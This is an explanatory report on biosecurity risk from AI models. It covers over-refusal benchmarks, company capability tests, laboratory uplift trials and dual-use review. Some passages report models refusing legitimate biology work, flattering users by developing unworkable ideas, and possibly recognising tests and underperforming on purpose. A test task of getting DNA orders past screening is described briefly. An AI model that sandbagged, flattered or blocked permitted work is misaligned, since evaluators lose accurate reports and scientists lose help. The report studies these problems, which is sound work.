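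Two of Peppin's co-authors, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, had earlier helped write *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which applies this test to studies of open models. It faults a 2023 biosecurity paper for not considering how someone might attempt bioterrorism without AI, and for making no comparison with information on the internet. The 2023 paper also left out existing controls on raw materials and didn't examine how easily people could get round the safeguards on closed models.

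The marginal-risk test is sensible, but a fair comparison has to account for how hard it may be to find and put together information that is technically online. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a complete answer from a chatbot and searching for the pieces, probably without success.

The test can also hide a gradual increase in risk if a developer compares each new model only with the most recent ones. Suppose each model raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the previous model. No single release looks important, but after ten releases the chance has risen by 20 points. OpenAI avoids this problem in its threshold for High capability by comparing every model with the tools available in 2021.

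### What caution costs

New duties would burden small university groups most. If each review took a researcher 40 hours, reviewing all 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database would take about 48,000 hours, or nearly 27 years of full-time work for one person. A large company can hire someone to do its share, while a small group might have to take its only model-builder away from research. A narrow trigger that applied to one model in twenty would reduce the total to about 2,400 hours, so the larger figure is mainly an argument against a badly drafted rule.

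Delays could also lead to deaths. If a model leads to a treatment that saves 10,000 people a year, a month's delay in getting the treatment would mean about 830 more deaths. But releasing the model a month late probably wouldn't delay the treatment by a month, because clinical trials take years. Vaccine researchers could also use the model through managed access while a review continued. Still, Ouagrham-Gormley warns that exaggerating threats can lead to rules that limit medical and industrial uses, and she cites biosecurity projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as examples of expensive programmes that didn't work.

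### Refusing the wrong requests

Researchers have measured how often language models refuse to help with legitimate biology, which is one drawback of caution. For *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) had 14 experts write 107 research tasks. Of these, 61 are "Routine" tasks adapted from published studies, and one of them resembles work on antivenoms. The other 46 are fictional "Red-Team" tasks with a hidden hazard, which usually becomes clear only if the model analyses an attached file. The researchers ran every task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software it works through.

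SecureBio's benchmark, described in *BioTIER*, consists of 542 questions written by 15 experts. When an ordinary member of the public asks, models should answer 144 of them and refuse the other 398, but verified scientists should get answers to 149 of those 398. The researchers put each question to 52 models ten times.

| | Wintermute and colleagues | *BioTIER* |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests refused | 7–74% | about 0–24% |
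| Hazardous requests refused | 1–62% | 5.6–96.4% |

Nearly all the systems that Wintermute and colleagues tested refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks. Systems that refused more Routine tasks also tended to refuse more Red-Team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Most refusals came from companies' automatic filters, which blocked the request before the model started work. These filters seem to react to alarming words, so they block a biologist's request that contains the word "pathogen" but miss a toxin in a data file.

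This is strong evidence that the filters are crude, but the comparison may make them look worse than they are in ordinary use. The experts wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the Routine tasks were full of them. Some Routine tasks also have potential for misuse, so Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that a model should accept all of them.

Asking models to judge the danger didn't clearly solve the problem. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of Red-Team tasks when asked to judge them, compared with 13% when asked to do them. But in one setup, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of Routine tasks when judging them, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked.

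The results on the BioTIER benchmark are less discouraging for biologists. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls over-refusal "a minority failure mode," and most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest model on hazardous questions and also refused the largest share of harmless ones, about 24%, mostly on subjects close to dangerous ones. The results probably differ from those of the other benchmark because BioTIER consists of single questions, while the other uses research tasks with several steps, where one refusal can stop the whole task.

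Safeguards can improve without blocking more legitimate work. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the hazardous questions in *BioTIER* rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. But a strict model prevents little if attackers can use a permissive one, and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions. A sceptic can conclude that strict duties on one company achieve little, while SecureBio's researchers conclude that all developers need a common minimum standard. *BioTIER* doesn't measure how accurate or useful the permissive models' answers are, so neither conclusion is secure yet.

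The changes between May and July also show a problem for open science. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive, by 15 and 12 percentage points respectively. A biologist who repeats a colleague's work on a company's service may get a different result because the company has changed a filter. With open weights, she can run the same model. A university that uses managed access could keep a fixed version available to approved researchers, but somebody would have to pay for it after the grant ended.

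### Should rules wait for better evidence?

Peppin and colleagues want researchers to study the whole chain from intention to attack and to concentrate on models built or specially trained for biology. They also want precise threat models before governments require tests. A precise threat model would identify the attacker, a step the attacker can't manage today, and how the AI would make that step achievable. Researchers could then compare people who attempt the step with and without the model.

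This would improve most of the proposals for outside review. Peppin and colleagues point out, for example, that a developer could avoid a rule for "biological models" by changing the share of biological data in the training set. They also think computing-power thresholds, like the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose, are impractical for such small models.

Nobody can ethically test every step of a biological attack with a real pathogen, and *BioTIER* notes that even partial uplift studies are slow and expensive. If governments wait for complete evidence, they may not act until after an attack. Tests with the harmless substitutes that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest are less conclusive, but researchers can run them now.

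If a developer holds back the weights of a harmless model for three months, science loses three months of open use, but a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't get them back. This is a reason to test before an open release, though it could justify endless delay unless reviewers have a deadline and must say what result would satisfy them.

The two sides are closer on biological models than their general arguments suggest. Bloomfield and colleagues would regulate only a narrow class of advanced models. Peppin and colleagues think it "would be irresponsible" to dismiss the risk, and they want continual assessment, particularly of models trained on biological data. A sceptic could, without contradiction, expect the student with the immune-escape model to have it tested before she posts the weights and oppose a law requiring every protein designer to do the same.

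## Can company tests tell whether a language model would help someone make a weapon?

Testing a model before release only helps if the test can detect a danger. Companies and outside researchers use four main kinds of test for language models: they ask the model questions, set it tasks on a computer, have people write plans with its help, or have people work in a laboratory with its help to see what they can make. The later kinds are closer to a real attempt, but they take longer and usually cost more to repeat, so companies preparing a release mostly depend on the earlier ones.

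Company tests are better at showing that a model is too weak to help someone make a weapon than at showing that a strong model would help. A beginner probably won't get far with a model that can't explain why an ordinary virology experiment failed. But a beginner whose model can explain it may still fail for reasons that no set of questions would reveal.

### Question sets

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is one of the hardest question sets. Its 322 questions ask what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it, often with an image to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that SecureBio tried to write questions whose answers nobody could find online. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

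In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better on the test than 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. Hindustan Times reported in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that by May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, while novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28%.

Novices with a model beat experts without one, but scored only about half as high as the latest models did alone. The novices may have had older models, which would explain some of the gap. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested them, also found that models often did better alone than when novices used them. A model's score measures what it can answer alone, and a beginner may get much less out of the model.

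Companies rely heavily on question sets to test their models for biological danger. In June 2025 Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, examined what eight companies had published about such tests of their latest models. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. On most of the public sets, models already scored near the top of the scale, so readers could learn very little from another high score.

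Some of these sets were also poor measures of danger from the start. In one, the model has to find an error that the test's writers put into a published laboratory method, but an attacker could look up the correct method. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions in another popular set resembled a science quiz. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative, but still doubted that anyone could infer from a model's score that it would really help an attacker.

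Low scores are more useful than high ones. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that if testers have tried hard to draw out a model's best performance and it still clearly lacks some knowledge, we can be more confident that it doesn't pose the corresponding risk. Companies used to rely on such results. METR says they can't rule out danger with question sets alone now that models beat experts on most of them.

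Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing by June 2025 about whether they tested for biological danger. That count is now out of date for at least xAI, which was relying on safeguards by the end of 2025, suggesting that it had assessed its models. Outsiders have also tested an Alibaba model.

### Tasks on a computer

That test was part of *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which measures whether a model can complete a task using software tools. The researchers gave eight models three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that would join up correctly, writing instructions for a laboratory robot, and getting a DNA order past the screening that DNA companies use. They kept the wording of the third task private.

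The models were compared with people who had a biology doctorate or equivalent experience, and who had programmed for at least two years. Between 9 and 13 people attempted each task, and each had up to five hours to finish it. Both people and models could earn part marks.

| | Experts, average score | Models, range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 33% | 70–100% |
| Instructing a laboratory robot | 20% | 51–100% |
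| Getting past DNA screening | 22% | 39–78% |

The last row covers only four models, because three of the others refused every attempt and a fourth refused more than 90% of them. Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, so their statement that every model beat the median expert on every task can't apply where a model never attempted the task. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 refused few, if any, attempts and beat the experts' average on all three tasks.

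The experts' scores probably understate their ability. The experts had to write code for jobs biologists normally do with a design program or by hand, and several lost marks for programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting people use their usual tools next time.

The researchers also tested the robot task in a real laboratory with a harmless DNA kit. A person sent OpenAI's o4-mini photographs of the robot and any error messages, and the model corrected its instructions. All three attempts produced the right DNA. The model did worse in simulation, perhaps because it didn't always check its own work there. Three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the model can do the task outside the simulator and that a test without feedback can underestimate a model.

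A high score on a task like this is good evidence that a model can do that step, but much weaker evidence about a whole project. If a project has eight steps and someone has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all eight right on the first try is 0.8^8, or about 17%. They can repeat the steps that fail, but only if they can tell which ones failed.

Newer tests of this kind have similar limits. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asks models to plan the assembly of DNA and checks the plans in a simulator, which can't reproduce every variation in materials and handling. It gives the model a single request, although scientists usually go back and forth with a model as results come in. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a test made up of 100 routine tasks. It uses raw experimental data because, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*,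 ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. That should make the results more realistic, but the test doesn't involve a person doing lab work.

### Written plans

In a written-plan trial, some people use a model and others use only the internet, and experts then grade their plans. The early trials that sceptics cite found little or no clear benefit from using a model, but more recent results are less reassuring. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus (producing it from its genetic material), according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

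Anthropic has run such trials with experts. Hindustan Times reports that people with doctorates who used the company's Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology than those with only the internet. However, every plan reportedly contained errors serious enough to make the experiment fail. In another exercise, biologists used Mythos to plan a catastrophic attack, and even the best plans were flawed. The model also tended to flatter its users, and often enthusiastically developed an expert's unworkable idea instead of suggesting another.

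A fatal error in a written plan doesn't prove that the model is safe, because graders judge whether the plan would work as written, while a competent team would try it, see it fail and change it. The error matters most for people who couldn't find it, who are also the least able to carry out the rest of the plan. A failed plan is therefore fairly good evidence that the model wouldn't enable a beginner working alone to make a weapon, but weaker evidence about a skilled group with time.

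A good plan produced in a trial shows only that the model can help someone write down what to do, because nobody in the trial has to obtain materials or do the work.

A test's result also depends on how it is scored. In its 2025 trial with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic expressed uplift as a multiple of the score people achieved with the internet alone, which was 25%. Ho and Berg point out that one of Anthropic's thresholds for significant additional risk appeared to be a fivefold improvement, which would require a score of 125%. If scores stopped at 100%, the largest possible improvement was fourfold, and a model that helped everyone write a perfect plan would have stayed under the threshold. The threshold would make sense if scores could go above 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the range.

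Any threshold defined as a multiple doesn't account for the starting score. A rise from 2% to 10% is fivefold, and so is a rise from 15% to 75%, though the second would bring far more people close to success. If the internet group scores above 20%, a fivefold improvement is impossible because the maximum score is 100%. A company could avoid these problems by also setting an absolute score that it would regard as dangerous.

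Ho and Berg found that companies often withheld other basic facts, such as who had tried to get dangerous answers from the model and how hard they had tried. Companies have good reason to keep a marking scheme for attack plans private, but it's hard to see how the range of possible scores could help an attacker. Anthropic had still published more than the other companies, with ten biological tests for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Readers could find the 125% problem only because Anthropic had disclosed the threshold and the baseline.

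### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether beginners could do the work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

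They then had 39 sessions of four hours each, over eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

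Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). One more success would have made the model group's completion rate almost equal to the internet group's, and two more would have made it higher.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step.

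Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that a model makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results fit anything from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of about 160%. They estimated an 85.5% probability that models help at all.

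The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't exclude a doubling. Suppose a model really doubles the success rate in the three main tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)²

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436 ≈ 320

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last term is the difference the trial is designed to detect. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. That lowers the requirement to about 250 people per group, but they had fewer than a third of that.

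The researchers had expected to need far fewer people. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than almost anyone had expected. The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success in the main tasks and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

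Hong and colleagues also made some of the work easier than it would be for an attacker. They gave participants a laboratory and supplies, and let them attempt the tasks separately without combining them into one project. Other conditions made the work harder. An attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, and would presumably care more about the result than a paid volunteer. It isn't obvious which set of differences matters more.

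The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a member on the advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main measure before the work began, so they couldn't choose a more convenient one afterwards.

### Why do the results differ so much?

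*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes the laboratory trial and the computer-based study of novices, which appeared in the same month, as the most rigorous attempts yet to measure this risk. The two studies' estimates of how much a model helps differ widely, and the British result is closer to that of the computer-based study.

| | What people did | With a model, compared with the internet only |
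|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Answered biology questions on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63–6.87) |
| UK AI Security Institute, as reported by Transformer | Wrote plans for recovering a virus | Almost 5 times as likely to write a workable plan |
| Hong and colleagues | Worked in a laboratory | About 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (0.74–2.62) |

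These figures are consistent because they measure different things. Someone can copy the model's answer to a question, or most of a written plan. In a laboratory, they also have to recognise which advice is wrong, handle the materials and work out why something failed. At any of these steps, a beginner can lose the advantage the model provided.

The British institute also reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model, and that models were more helpful than experts with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments. The finding about novices doesn't necessarily contradict the American result, because novices who succeed with a model might also have succeeded without it. In the American trial, five people produced the virus using only the internet, and 55% of the internet group grew cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult for beginners without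 a mentor.

How people used the models probably explains more of the gap. Experts write the test questions, and they have already noticed what matters and can describe it in technical terms. Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a bad answer. In their trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of failing cells might have been the most useful thing to show a model. But people who used models more didn't do better in the cell task, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

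*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested the obvious explanation, that the beginners lacked hands-on skill, which would support the sceptics. The researchers, from SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, where a participant first had to choose the right pieces from a list. That choice requires no manual skill, and a good model should be able to help with it.

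Of the 60 people in the model group who had ordered materials, 29 made a last attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) made the right DNA. Of the others, 27 were using the wrong combination of pieces and four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The original analysis gave a success rate of 21% because it counted 56 people as having ordered the right materials, even though many had ordered several pieces, of which only some were right. That lower rate made the difficulty seem to be in the lab work.

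The models had often given participants bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. If all 60 participants had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have made the right DNA, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who started with a workable plan may also have been more careful workers. Still, the reanalysis is good evidence that some of what looked like a lack of manual skill was the result of bad advice from the models, which developers can correct.

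In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), another group at SecureBio, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for abilities that differ greatly in how hard they are to acquire. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

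The trial supports part of this. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to keep cells alive. But 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the three main tasks in eight weeks, even though they had a laboratory, supplies and a harmless virus to work with. Even if basic skills are enough, combining them is much harder than learning them one at a time. We don't know how many more participants would have succeeded with a few extra months, which matters most to Jia and colleagues' argument.

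Nobody has publicly tested whether a model helps people make a real pathogen or produce an agent at scale. Hindustan Times notes that such an experiment could violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Microsoft researchers designed thousands of altered sequences to test DNA screening, but didn't make any of them because they had heard that others might interpret doing so as weapons work. So even the most realistic trials will probably always use harmless substitutes.

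### Close to a threshold

A company has to classify each model before releasing it, so it can't wait until all of this is settled. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not shown that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a weapon, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, so it added protections as a precaution. Ho and Berg thought the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make weapons, but they largely agreed with Anthropic because the tests didn't rule out that possibility either.

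In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's higher threshold.

A model can help a well-funded team a great deal without meeting the CB-2 threshold, which requires that the team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist. But the difference is hard to measure. If graders gave a team's plan 40 out of 100 when the team worked alone, 60 when it had a model and 80 when it had the specialist, the model would have provided half the improvement that the specialist did. CB-2 doesn't define how close the model must come to count as a replacement, so it's unclear whether 60 is enough, or whether 70 would be.

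An experiment to find these numbers would be extremely difficult, partly because it couldn't recruit many such specialists. METR adds that success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new. The laboratory trial of novices had known right answers, but nobody can know whether a plan for a new weapon is right unless somebody builds it. METR also says that studies of expert teams need stricter oversight because the work itself is more dangerous.

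Evidence from the earlier Mythos model partly supports Anthropic's judgement. That model often encouraged experts to pursue bad ideas, while a good specialist tells a team when its idea won't work, so the model's help was no substitute for a specialist's. But this evidence concerns a different model, and developers have good reason to make their models better at criticism, because ordinary scientists want that too.

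When the evidence is unclear, the company's decision depends heavily on its default assumption. Anthropic's approach with Opus 4 was to treat a model as dangerous unless tests could rule that out. A company that instead waits for evidence that a model is dangerous will classify fewer models that way, even with identical test results. An outsider judging the decision on Mythos 5 needs to know both which approach Anthropic used and how the model scored.

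### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. But models can sometimes detect a test and may then behave differently. A model might refuse a question it would answer for an ordinary user, or give a worse answer than it could. SecureBio lists this among the reasons a score may be too low and says that nobody has conclusively solved the problem.

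Liu and colleagues disguised the purpose of the DNA-screening task in ABC-Bench, but the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models identified it as potentially dangerous and refused. A company would want its models to refuse a stranger, but when a model refuses a tester, its ability remains unknown. If Liu and colleagues had counted each refusal as a failure, models that refused every attempt at this task would have scored zero on it and might have looked like the safest in the study, even though some had perfect scores on other tasks.

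Open refusals are easy to count, and a company can avoid most of them by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses. A model that deliberately gives plausible wrong answers is much harder to detect, because it looks the same as a model that lacks the knowledge. Testers can compare the model's performance on dangerous problems with its performance on similar but harmless ones. A much lower score on the dangerous problems would be suspicious, though it could also mean that the developer had removed dangerous material from the training data.

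A model may be less likely to recognize a trial with people as a test, because a confused beginner who asks about cloudy cells over several weeks looks much more like an ordinary user than a list of 322 expert questions does. But a model that withheld help from the participants would still appear to provide no uplift.

SecureBio warns that, as more depends on the scores, a developer could also train a model to do badly on a particular test while its underlying ability kept growing. Tests that the developer hasn't seen would make this harder.

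### False alarms

Question sets are likely to make a harmless model look dangerous, because a model can answer expert questions correctly and still be of little use to the beginner the company is worried about.

The precautions for Opus 4 may not have been needed against beginners. In the laboratory trial, one group could use Opus 4 without its safety filters from the first day, along with o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists. That group did no better in the main tasks than people with only the internet. METR says this result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. It doesn't prove that the precautions were unnecessary, because the trial had so little statistical power that it could have missed a doubling in success, and it didn't test experts.

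False alarms mainly harm legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the filters block. A company can correct a false alarm later by relaxing the filters, which a more realistic trial could justify. The filters also take months to build, so METR recommends developing them before a trial shows they are needed. Using the filters early gives developers time to make them block fewer harmless requests.

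### Missed dangers

The realistic tests are more likely to make the opposite mistake and miss a real effect. A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would fail to detect a doubling of the odds nearly two times in three.

Larger trials would help, and they aren't especially expensive by industry standards. The first trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. At the same cost per person, a trial with 640 participants would come to about $8 million, but the actual cost would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since four people had to work on the first trial for more than a year.

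Even a perfect trial would soon be out of date. Companies released four new frontier models while this trial was running, and they usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore suggests running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check what the cheaper tests mean. SecureBio similarly suggests identifying exactly where a model misled people in the laboratory and turning those points into quick tests to run on every new model. The study of the trial's transcripts is a first attempt at this. It found that newer models avoid several of the old mistakes, which is a reason not to apply the 2025 result to them.

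Trials of beginners also can't show how much a model helps people with laboratory experience, who may gain more from it. Hindustan Times reports that the field still lacks good data on whether models give the most help to people with that experience or to people who are very skilled at using AI.

Missing a danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm, as SecureBio emphasises, so a weak result in a trial shouldn't cancel a worrying result from another test. For a model that stays on a company's computers, six months of uncertainty may be tolerable if the company has safeguards in place and can tighten them when the next trial's results arrive. METR says its proposal depends on this and doesn't work for irreversible releases. A developer planning to publish a strong model's weights would need the evidence beforehand, and no current test can supply it in the few weeks developers usually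 allow.

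## Do researchers recognise danger in the biological models they build?

AI companies test language models for biological danger because they already suspect it might be there. Most builders of biological AI models don't routinely run such tests, so a model will probably go untested unless someone on the team thinks of misuse, and experienced people can go decades without thinking of it.

In 2021 the organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs, to talk about how others could misuse such tools. "The thought had never previously struck us," its researchers wrote in a paper with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London. They had spent decades using computers to improve people's health. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*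 (2022), they realised while preparing the talk that their own software could also be used to harm it, and they described the experience as a wake-up call for their field.

Drug developers routinely check whether a molecule might be poisonous, so the team had the relevant knowledge, but nobody had asked them to consider how an attacker might use it. They wrote that people in drug discovery get no training in thinking about misuse, and that machine-learning research doesn't require it. They wanted universities to teach the subject early, especially to computing students, and funders to ask applicants about the wider effects of their work. Their experience suggests that this could help, since it took only one invitation for them to consider misuse.

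But this is one company's account of its own experience, and it concerns chemicals rather than germs. Hundreds of protein designers and other biologists have since signed statements about misuse, so a team starting today would find it harder to say it had never thought of the risk.

Experts can also consider the danger and doubt it. *Virologist Opinions* describes interviews in which virologists hesitated to accept that AI could help design worse pathogens. They said that nature is best at making pathogens worse, and that scientists can't routinely do it themselves. They also struggled to see why an attacker would bother with AI when biology already offers deadly options. These arguments may be right for many models, but they are less convincing for a model built to predict or design viral proteins. Wang, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating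 future pandemics*, cite AI-designed viral proteins that worked in laboratory tests and evaded immune defences, although a protein is much less than a whole virus.

### Three referrals

The practice of asking people to foresee danger is older in laboratory biology than in AI. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told its funding agencies to pick out any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Roughly, this means a germ that could cause a pandemic and has been made more contagious or more harmful by researchers. A departmental panel would weigh the risks and benefits before the agency decided whether to fund the work.

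The panel could review only what an agency sent it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and its *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that the panel had received three proposals by September 2022, all from the same institute within NIH. Two of the projects dated from 2013, and the government had already halted them once during an earlier funding pause, so at most one project came to light because of the new rule in about five years.

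The earlier pause had covered 21 projects, compared with three under the 2017 rule, but the two had different scopes. The pause applied to work expected to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more harmful or easier to spread. The 2017 rule applied only to pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent, and it exempted surveillance and vaccine production, so very few projects may have qualified. Nobody knows how many proposals the agencies should have referred, so three could be nearly all of them or a small fraction.

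GAO criticised HHS for not defining "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people could take it to mean that the dangerous result was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. Under either reading, an agency could fund a project with a 30% chance of producing a pandemic pathogen without referring it. NIH officials said the criteria were clear enough. Yet the institute that made all three referrals had written its own guidance, advising staff to lean towards including doubtful cases.

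GAO recommended a written standard. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, and had not carried it out by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). The American policy of July 2026 covers work with a substantial risk of a dangerous outcome, and officials could also easily disagree about what "substantial" means.

This record mostly shows how well funders recognise danger. Separate rules did call for researchers to identify their own dual-use research of concern, but only for certain experiments with listed agents.

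### Eighteen experts and four student projects

Vague wording would matter less if danger were obvious to anyone who looked. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) tested whether it is. The participants were 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students who had recently taken part in iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. Each participant read descriptions of up to four real iGEM projects, answered questions adapted from US government guidance, and rated each project's risk from 1 to 5.

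Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project, and on two projects their ratings covered four of the five possible levels. When Greene and colleagues asked what share of all synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern, the experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%. The researchers had expected experts to agree with one another more than students did, but found no evidence that they did. The government's questions didn't seem to help either, as students' average ratings of the projects hardly changed after they answered them.

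The experts also disagreed about what to do. Given eight possible precautions, two randomly chosen experts agreed on about 60% of them. They agreed most often (81% of the time) on the two precautions few of them wanted, changing or stopping a project. On the other six they agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

One of the four teams had engineered a fungus to kill cockroaches. The students had considered accidents and built in a way to limit its spread outdoors, but they didn't address whether someone could apply their methods to other pathogens. iGEM regards the project as a near miss and added new rules afterwards. The experts in the study, who didn't know what iGEM had concluded, gave the project the lowest average risk rating of the four, at 1.6 out of 5. The ratings don't show whether iGEM overestimated the risk or the experts underestimated it.

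Real review panels would probably disagree less than Greene and colleagues' reviewers did, because those reviewers worked alone, couldn't put questions to the teams, and were given projects deliberately chosen as borderline. But a panel may never hear a minority objection if, by chance, it includes no one who holds that view. Two of the eight experts who reviewed one project wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts would agree with them, a random panel of five has a (3/4)⁵, or about 24%, chance of including none of these people. For another project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the same calculation gives (7/8)⁵, or about 51%. These figures are rough, because eight experts are too few to estimate the shares well.

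### What carries over to models

Hanke and colleagues' proposal has almost the same problem as the phrase "reasonably anticipated". It would require a review before training when developers can reasonably expect a capability of concern, so people could still disagree about how likely the capability must be. The rule that developers should assume a model will work as intended removes part of the problem, because reviewers would have no reason to disagree about whether it will work. Greene and colleagues suspect that this kind of disagreement explains why experts rated projects as less risky than students did, since experts have seen more projects fail.

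A model builder also has an advantage over a laboratory biologist who unexpectedly makes a pathogen more dangerous, because the biologist already has the pathogen. A builder who checks a finished model before publishing it and finds an unexpected ability can still keep the weights private or delete them.

Other parts of the laboratory system have no equivalent in model building. A biologist who works with a dangerous virus has to deal with a biosafety officer, a committee and rules for handling the organism, any of which may prompt a question about misuse. A model builder may never touch an organism, and so may never face these checks. Hanke and colleagues add that many groups publish their models without peer review, which removes another chance for somebody to notice a problem.

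### Developers who did look

Some developers have checked their models for danger before any rule required it. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, documented a risk assessment and tests for dangerous capability. They left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data, as did the developers of ESM3 for the version whose weights anyone can download, according to Epoch AI. These developers had no common standard to follow. Hanke and colleagues say that developers who have reviewed their models had to improvise decisions about misuse.

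To find out whether leaving data out has worked, developers can check how well the model predicts the effects of mutations. They take a protein for which a laboratory has already measured many mutations, and the model ranks those mutations from most to least damaging. The usual measure of success, which Wang and colleagues use to compare protein models, is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking and the laboratory's:

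ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1)

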